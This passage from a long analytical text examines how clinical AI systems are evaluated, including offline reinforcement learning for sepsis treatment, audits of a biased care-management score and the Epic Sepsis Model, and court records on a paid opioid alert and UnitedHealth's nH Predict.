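The software can then compute a value for every action. Suppose 70% of patients given a low dose in some state move to a state worth 60 points and 30% move to one worth −20. The low dose is then worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36 points. The software repeats this calculation across all states until the best action in each one stops changing. The resulting list of best actions is its policy.

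### Estimating a policy's value from other doctors' patients

No doctor had followed the AI Clinician's policy, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the doctor did what the policy recommends. If doctors choose the recommended action a quarter of the time in some state, a record in which they chose it is weighted by four for that step, and the method multiplies these weights across all the steps in the record.

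Little usable data may remain. The average patient's record had about 14 steps. If doctors had an 80% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, independent of the other steps, only about 4% of records would match it throughout. The estimate would then rest mostly on those few patients, who may differ from the rest.

On 79,073 admissions to other units, the median estimate was 84.5 points for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Taken at face value and ignoring any discount for delayed rewards, these estimates imply that the AI policy would cut deaths from about 22 to 8 in every 100 patients. Such a large effect should raise suspicion because, as Komorowski and colleagues note, all attempts to find new sepsis treatments over the previous 10–15 years had failed.

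Critics led by Jeter found that a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors' own policy in most runs of their version of the analysis. In reply, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the method had judged the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the same error could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. This answers the simplest version of the criticism, but their explanation also implies that the method can give a high score to a dangerous policy because of who happened to receive the treatment, and this can happen in subtler ways too.

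### Confounding

The underlying problem is confounding, in which something that affects the choice of treatment also affects the outcome. Suppose 200 patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can see that half are mildly ill and half severely ill. A drug would lower the risk of death from 10% to 5% in the mildly ill and from 50% to 45% in the severely ill. Doctors give it to 20 of the mildly ill patients and 80 of the severely ill ones. Of the 100 patients who receive the drug, 37 die, compared with 18 of the 100 who do not. Software that learns from these records will estimate that the drug roughly doubles the death rate, even though it lowers the risk of death in both groups.

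Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found this bias against aggressive treatment in policies learned from real data. The bias can also favour aggressive treatment. If doctors stop vasopressors for dying patients who have chosen comfort care, these drugs will look better than they are.

Confounding also weakens the AI Clinician's most striking result, that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice. The software mostly recommended doses that doctors already used fairly often, so patients who received very different doses were often unusual, perhaps because they were deteriorating despite normal care. Martin-Loeches and Zhang conclude that the association does not show that following the model improves outcomes. The system's developers, Komorowski and colleagues, wrote in 2019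 that it was nowhere near ready for use on patients.

Dividing time into blocks can even make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises at 1:30 and a nurse increases the insulin at 1:40, within the same block. Many studies pair the actions in each block with the measurements from the block before, so the insulin appears to come first and the rise in blood sugar looks like its result. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) found that this happened to more than 70% of such same-block pairs in real intensive care records.

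Frost and colleagues then trained software on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes. With four-hour blocks, every policy performed worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data. When the policies were evaluated on data grouped into blocks, their predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than the returns they achieved. The simulation involved insulin and used random gaps between decisions, so the size of the effect in sepsis is unknown. But the AI Clinician and many of its successors also use four-hour blocks.

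### What to reward

Even with perfect data, someone must still decide what the software should aim for. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that rewarding short stays can favour premature discharge. Suppose a policy loses one point for each day a patient spends in hospital, and that sending a certain kind of patient home three days early raises the risk of dying at home by two percentage points. If the records end at discharge, they omit the additional deaths, so early discharge gains three points with no recorded harm.

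Adding a penalty for death fixes this only if the penalty exceeds 150 points per death. At 100 points, the extra risk adds a penalty of only two points, so the software still sends the patient home. Whoever sets the penalty is deciding how many hospital days a life is worth, even if they think of it as a technical setting.

Published rewards contain similar judgments. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a sepsis reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, with smaller terms for organ function and blood lactate and a penalty of 10 for breaking treatment guidelines. Because survival and death are 30 points apart, and leaving aside the smaller terms and a cap on extreme totals, breaking a guideline increases the expected reward only if it raises the patient's chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points, a threshold few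 doctors would defend if asked directly.

Researchers also disagree about when to measure mortality. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients", and pointed to trials in which better blood pressure or urine output was accompanied by worse long-term survival. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, prefer survival to discharge from intensive care. They argue that software should be judged only on outcomes within its control, and that penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge may train it against stabilising and discharging patients.

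Their concern is reasonable when data are scarce, because late deaths from unrelated causes add noise. But some late deaths result from what happened in intensive care, such as lasting kidney damage, and a reward that stops at discharge leaves them out. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) offers some evidence for counting deaths after discharge. It used 47,144 stays to train one sedation policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths within 30 days of discharge. Patients whose care was closer to the pain-only policy died slightly more often (a correlation of 0.12), while those whose care was closer to the joint policy died less often (−0.32). These correlations may be confounded in the same way as the AI Clinician's, so they justify testing the joint policy but are not enough to justify adopting it.

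A reward based only on survival, over any period, also treats all survivors alike, whether they recover enough to go home or spend the rest of their lives in a nursing home. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score each patient's course from 1 to 5 from discharge summaries, then trained a reward to reproduce the resulting ranking. In retrospective tests, the policy learned from this reward was associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, while mortality was similar to that under rewards for survival alone.

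The scale reflects value judgements. It scores a death after rapid or potentially preventable decline as 1, and a death after a long illness that treatment could not reverse as 2. That ordering helps software learn which deaths doctors might have prevented, but some patients would rather die quickly than after weeks on machines.

Xu and colleagues also use a language model, which writes candidate reward functions as computer code. They report scores 60–77% above those of clinicians on three tasks, but these come from importance sampling on past records. Automation makes rewards easier to write but doesn't settle which one is right. Zhao recommends testing many plausible rewards as a main part of any study. If small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the specification has a problem, and researchers should not simply choose the policy that scores best. Zhao also advises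 making absolute limits into rules instead of large penalties, because software will exceed a limit when the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

### Finding out whether treatment improves

The most direct remedy is to estimate outcomes with and without treatment, and to rank patients by the difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that this requires either large randomised trials with detailed patient data, or records that include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. It is hard to verify that records are this complete, because they don't show what doctors noticed but did not write down. Liu and colleagues reduce the danger by flagging treatments that are rare in the data and offering doctors several options.

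*Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) describes how researchers can use an existing trial to check whether a model ranks patients by benefit. They rank the participants by predicted benefit, take a top group such as the highest fifth, and compare those in it who received the treatment with those who did not. Because treatment was assigned at random, the difference estimates the benefit in that group. If the benefit is no larger than in the trial as a whole, the ranking does not help doctors choose whom to treat, even if it accurately predicts who will die.

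A policy that does well in evaluation may still fail in use, because doctors change or ignore its advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a newer sepsis model that scored higher than doctors on the records of 6,928 patients. In cases where the plausible treatments differed widely, which is where doctors most want help, the model's advantage was significantly smaller and may have disappeared. The team then gave six difficult written cases to 228 critical care physicians.

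A panel of five experts had rated the possible treatments without seeing the model's advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time, although following the advice every time would have achieved only 31.8%. Many of them adjusted poor advice into a better treatment. Physicians without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw a list of treatments to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation. Nobody could have predicted these results from the records alone. Expert ratings are also only a proxy for survival.

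Zhao arranges the evidence for such systems in steps, from choosing a clinically sensible goal and checking whether the records can support a comparison, through estimates and stress tests, to studies with real patients and monitoring after launch. Few systems reach the later steps. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used reinforcement learning on past data. Only three had tested their models in a prospective trial with people, two used simulators, and 45 relied on old records alone.

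Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test of a model in use is a cluster randomised trial, which randomises doctors or wards instead of patients. Randomising whole wards stops doctors who have learned from the model's advice from applying it to patients in the comparison group.

After launch, a hospital needs to track who receives treatment and how patients in each group fare, as well as the model's accuracy. In the worked case, a fall in survival from 40% to 20% would be distinguishable from chance after about 100 patients in group B. Introducing the model on some wards before others, in random order, would let the hospital compare wards with and without it while the decision can still be reversed. This would be fairer than comparing results before and after launch.

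## Audits and follow-up of systems in use

Hospitals and insurers have often started using clinical AI before anyone outside the developing company had checked it. Researchers can then use records to compare its predictions with what happened to patients, or to examine how care changed after its introduction. Two such audits, one of a score that allocated extra nursing support and one of a sepsis alert, are among the best-known evidence that widely used systems can serve patients badly. Other studies link sepsis alerts to fewer deaths, and those claims need the same scrutiny.

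### A care-management score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* examined a commercial algorithm's inputs, label and scores, along with the medical records of the patients it scored. Auditors rarely get this much access. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this class score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

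The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

To find out whether equal scores meant equal need, the team compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were in the year the score was supposed to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, 0.6 percentage points higher. Using other studies, the team calculated that these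 differences correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively, but it did not observe those deaths.

The scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients, so scores that predicted cost accurately underestimated how ill Black patients were. Black patients had less spending on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

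The team then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table shows who scored in the top 3% under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
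| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but the group then accounted for about a quarter less of the spending. An insurer that mainly wants to contain costs could therefore have a reason to prefer total cost as the label.

A better-known figure from the paper is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients who automatically qualify from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have that year, which no model could know in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

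Doctors could correct the scores but changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, keeping the enrolment rate at each score the same, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

After its analysis, the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on a national dataset of 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected because the new label included health and the test measured health. The reduction is also a change in who would qualify for help, not evidence that anyone became healthier.

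The product's later history is less clear. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group sold through its subsidiary Optum. New York regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, and the researchers had attributed the bias to the model being designed to predict cost.

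More than four years later, Ziad Obermeyer, the study's lead author, testified at a Senate Finance Committee hearing, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). He had worked with the company without pay to rebuild the algorithm, but did not know whether it was selling the rebuilt version or the original. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), he wrote that many of the biased algorithms remained in use. The committee's chairman offered a rough guess that 100 million patients were still affected, and Obermeyer gave no number in reply.

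The audit compared only two groups. Obermeyer argued in his testimony that the same bias should also affect poorer, rural and less educated patients, because they too face barriers to care. Another witness, Mark Sendak of the Health AI Partnership, told the senators that almost no empirical studies had looked for disability bias in algorithms in current use.

The audit also relies on the programmes' assumption that patients with the greatest needs gain the most from extra help. If that is wrong, the ranking by chronic conditions is also a poor guide to benefit. The evidence that the score passed over sicker Black patients is strong, but how much this harmed their health depends on how well the programme works, which the audit did not measure.

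### The Epic Sepsis Model outside its developer's tests

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Its first sepsis model, released in 2018, gave each inpatient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

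Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With an alert threshold of 6, it produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff who responded to just the first alert for each patient would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of those in the sample.

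Even the 843 cases overstate what the alert could add, because staff had already treated most of these patients promptly. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one in every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. An alert had the most obvious chance of bringing treatment forward for these patients.

Nurses and doctors could not easily have noticed this performance at the bedside. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a population. A missed case is even harder to notice because no alert appears.

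Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between their results and Epic's to two choices Epic made in developing the model. Epic counted cases by billing code, and it dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

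One hospital's result does not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the original model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A model that ranks patients poorly and often interrupts staff is unlikely to help much, but the Michigan audit did not measure deaths, so it is not evidence that the alert killed anyone.

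### Predicting what clinicians already suspect

The timing of a score matters because the medical records a model uses include what clinicians have already done. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. These orders raise the patient's score at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 5:00. A standard evaluation would count this as a prediction made almost three hours ahead, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. The original Epic model was especially prone to this problem because it used antibiotics as an input.

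In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the original Epic model's accuracy depended on clinicians' actions. The model had an AUC of 0.62 when they counted every score from before patients met the definition of sepsis, but the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also removed scores from after clinicians had begun to act. At that hospital, the model's modest accuracy seems to have come largely from data that reflected what clinicians were already doing.

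Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The study set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. In the table, lead time is the median time between the first alert and the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, among cases the model caught.

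| Health system | AUC | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Lead time over clinicians | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 7.1 hours | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 3.4 hours | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 1.4 hours | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 3.2 hours | 20.0% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Epic's own tests of the new version had found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside researchers roughly confirmed the developer's figures. Excluding scores generated after clinicians began to act lowered the new version's AUC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so most of its predictive performance does not depend on clinicians' orders.

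A higher AUC did not mean an earlier warning. Emory's AUC was 0.90, but half of its correct alerts came less than an hour and a half before clinicians acted. Michigan had the lowest AUC and the longest lead time. The same threshold also performed differently across sites. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or give its staff far more alerts than it expected.

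The last column of the table affects how to interpret the headline sensitivity. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of care if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 69.9% amounts to catching about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

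False alarms remain common. Unless the hospital silenced repeats, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may have inflated the accuracy figures. Their definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert look correct. They found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. The study did not evaluate effects on mortality. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

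### Sepsis alerts and lower mortality

Taj and colleagues' review describes two other alerts with more encouraging results. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) displays an alert in the patient's record for a clinician to confirm. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five US hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if not, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

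COMPOSER, a deep learning model, sends sepsis alerts to emergency department nurses. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two departments before and after its introduction. They used the earlier period to forecast what mortality would have been without the alert. Actual mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than the forecast (0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17%. If the alert caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 53 patients with sepsis. Staff also completed the recommended package of sepsis treatment 5.0 percentage points more often.

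The TREWS comparison is open to confounding, because clinicians confirm alerts more readily for some patients than for others. Suppose 600 of 1,000 flagged patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while 400 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the first group and 30% for the second, and prompt confirmation has no effect on survival. Of the 600 patients whose alerts are promptly confirmed, 72 (12%) die. Of the other 400, 68 (17%) die. The alert therefore appears to lower mortality by five percentage points, even though it prevented no deaths.

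The researchers may not have accounted for how clear the diagnosis looked or how busy the ward was in their adjustment, so Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

The study also does not compare care with and without TREWS, a problem that better records would not solve. All 6,877 patients had the alert, so the study compares only quick responses with slow ones. Even if quick responses save lives, the hospitals might have responded just as quickly before they had the software.

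COMPOSER's evaluation compares periods with and without the system, but as in other before-and-after comparisons, other things may have changed as well. For example, the group of patients who count as having sepsis may have changed. Suppose 110 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die in the year before an alert is introduced, a mortality of 11%. The next year, the alert prompts doctors to test and treat more people, so 200 milder cases also meet the definition, and four of them die. Mortality falls to 114 in 1,200, or 9.5%, even though there are still 110 deaths among the 1,000 patients who would have met the definition without the alert.

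Boussina and colleagues adjusted their forecast for season, long-term trends, other illnesses and how badly patients' organs were failing on arrival, which should remove part of such an effect. But they had no comparison department over the same months, and Taj and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate. Antibiotics came sooner only when the nurse acknowledged the alert and intended to notify a doctor immediately, which is consistent with a real effect of the alert. However, nurses may do that mostly for patients who are obviously ill, the same problem as with TREWS.

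Together, the two studies make a benefit plausible, and COMPOSER's is more informative because it includes a period without the alert. They do not contradict the poor results of the original Epic model, which is different software. Only about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, a share similar to that of Epic's second version, although COMPOSER's sensitivity was higher, at 80%. But each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month, and the alert came with a set procedure for telling a doctor, which may have helped.

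### Endoscopists' unaided detection after routine AI use

A system can also affect patients when it is switched off, if clinicians who work with it become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the software. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

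The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be small. After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

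The researchers suspect that doctors who grow used to the software's prompts search less carefully without them. A heavier workload is another serious possible explanation. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas with any equipment. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Assigning AI by date makes it harder for doctors to steer particular patients towards the software, but it does not make the two periods comparable.

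The speed of the change also makes it doubtful that these experienced endoscopists lost a skill built up over thousands of procedures, since three months is a short time for that to happen. They might have kept the skill and paid less attention on days without the software. Reminders or a regular quota of unaided examinations might quickly fix inattention, while lost skill would need retraining. Following the same doctors for longer, alongside doctors at centres that had not introduced AI, would help to separate these explanations from the effects of workload and season.

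Adenoma detection is also a surrogate endpoint. Some of the missed growths might have become cancer and many might not have, but the study did not follow patients long enough to tell. For now, the study is a reason to monitor unaided performance wherever AI becomes routine, but it is weaker evidence of harm than a randomised comparison would be.

### Which comparisons records can supply

Unlike the sepsis studies, the care-management audit could determine exactly who would have qualified under a different label, because choosing patients by score is a calculation that researchers can repeat with another label on the same records. Researchers can also count the patients a model misses, identify which groups they belong to and check whether the figures hold at another hospital. These analyses do not require knowing what would have happened to anyone under different care.

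Measuring an effect on deaths requires a comparison group, and some study designs provide a better one than others. One of the strongest observational examples in Taj and colleagues' review is a 2020 study by Escobar and colleagues of the Advance Alert Monitor, which warns of general deterioration in patients on hospital wards. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed its hourly scores and contacted the hospital's rapid response team if they were concerned.

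The programme reached 19 hospitals in stages, so the study could compare 15,487 hospitalisations that crossed the alert threshold where it was running with 28,462 where it had not yet started. Mortality within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), or 3.0 fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. The study compares having the system with not having it, which the TREWS study did not do, and it includes hospitals without the system for comparison, which the COMPOSER study lacked. But the order in which hospitals started was not randomised. If the early ones also had better-staffed response teams, some of the difference in deaths would have appeared without the software.

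## Court records and investigations: whose goal was built in

An audit can show what a score predicts and which patients it misses, but rarely why someone chose to predict that. The explanation is usually in contracts, emails, committee minutes and staff targets, which companies seldom publish. Prosecutors, congressional committees and plaintiffs' lawyers can force companies to hand these over. The documents are some of the best evidence of whose goal a system serves, but weak evidence of how many patients it helped or harmed.

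The statements in these files vary widely in reliability. A company that settles a criminal case may sign an admission, and a court or an inspector general may reach a finding after weighing evidence. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes they are true. Contracts and minutes from before the dispute are usually more reliable than anything either side writes after hiring lawyers.

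Lawsuits are also an unrepresentative sample. People sue over harm they can see and trace to somebody able to pay. A patient whose insurer approved a request within minutes, or who called a doctor because a chatbot persuaded them to, has nothing to sue about. The number of lawsuits therefore doesn't show how often a system causes harm, or whether it does more harm than good.

### An alert that an opioid maker paid for

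Practice Fusion funded its electronic records software through drug advertising rather than software sales, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2020). In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations by the US Department of Justice. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) reports that Practice Fusion asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid company to create an alert that would prompt doctors to prescribe the company's extended-release opioids. The settlement papers called the payer "Pharma Co. X". Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty in November 2020 to charges that included paying Practice Fusion for such recommendations.

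Practice Fusion's pain alert appeared in the patient's record during a visit. Bloomberg's *In Secret Deal With Drugmaker, Health-Records Tool Pushed Opioids to Doctors* (2020) reported that it asked about the patient's pain and then offered a menu of treatments that included opioids. It appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and the spring of 2019, and doctors could not tell that it was paid for from a marketing budget. Drug companies helped set the criteria for when doctors saw an alert, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*, and sometimes drafted the wording, according to DocWire News' *Electronic Health Records Company Practice Fusion Inc to Pay 145 Million*. Prosecutors said the pain alerts were inconsistent with the CDC's guidelines.

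HHS OIG's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020) reports that the vendor admitted to a kickback scheme aimed at increasing opioid prescriptions. Prosecutors charged it with two felonies but agreed to defer the case if it cooperated, and it paid a fine of about $25.4 million, according to the National Law Review. Most of the rest of the $145 million settled civil claims, which no court tested. Some of these claims concerned false statements about what the software could do rather than alerts.

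The case is the clearest example of a goal that a company paid for, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped to design, but some of those patients would have received the same drug anyway. The alerts followed written rules, not machine learning. A drug company could pay for a training label in the same way, and that would be harder for investigators to detect than a written rule.

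### nH Predict and the length of nursing stays

The US government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to provide Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage plans. An insurer therefore saves money when a member leaves a skilled nursing facility early. These facilities care for people recovering from falls, strokes or surgery. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will stay, based on what happened to similar patients.

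Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, 2026). His estate and other patients or their families are suing the company. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, made employees follow it under threat of dismissal, and issued a new denial each time a patient won an appeal (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

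UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the nH Predict software. Coordinators use the software to plan for discharge and to help decide when to review a patient's stay. They stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023.

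Even if all of this is true, the prediction could still affect when coverage ends. If the software predicts a stay of 17 days for one patient and 30 for another, and the coordinator schedules their reviews accordingly, the first patient's case could reach a doctor almost two weeks earlier. That doctor might apply the criteria honestly, without seeing the prediction, and end coverage on a day when nobody would otherwise have reviewed the case.

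According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, the health news outlet STAT, whose investigation preceded the lawsuit, cited internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, individual stays could vary more, but the forecast would still serve as a quota. No court has yet ruled on what the documents mean.

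*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, adds evidence about goals, drawn from more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was introducing several kinds of automation. In 2021 a company committee discussed a test of one model (not nH Predict). According to the minutes, reviews were faster and denials increased, and the extra denials were due to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. That explanation could be right, since a more careful reviewer may also deny more requests, but checking it would require an independent review of the patients' records.

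The same investigation found plainer evidence of a cost goal at another insurer, CVS. When CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals", it found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought should be denied. In 2022, CVS gave low priority to a plan to require fewer authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". The majority party's staff wrote the report and chose which documents to quote, but the quoted words come from the companies' own internal documents.

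Later figures suggest that the cost goal doesn't depend on nH Predict. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), in a letter to UnitedHealthcare, cited a denial rate for nursing facility admissions of 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. If coordinators did stop using nH Predict for these requests in 2023, denials did not fall afterwards. The company also refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, for which the court has accepted that it does not use nH Predict. The average at 16 smaller insurers was 41%. Removing the software may therefore change little if the insurer still gains from each refusal.

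### What the court will and won't decide

The judge dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. They concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise in its insurance documents that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care. A ruling for either side would not establish whether nH Predict's estimates are accurate or good for patients.

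On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce many of the documents it had withheld. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires the company to disclose nH Predict's development goals, whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, and the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. The company must also hand over performance reviews and pay records for the staff who make recommendations, and the files of its internal AI review board. The judge did not require it to produce the software's source code, data or rules. The plaintiffs may therefore learn much more about what the company wanted from nH Predict than about how it works. The public may learn even less, because parties usually exchange such documents without publishing them.

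By September 2026 the case had not reached trial. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, which the plaintiffs need to sue on behalf of other members. At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the company add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

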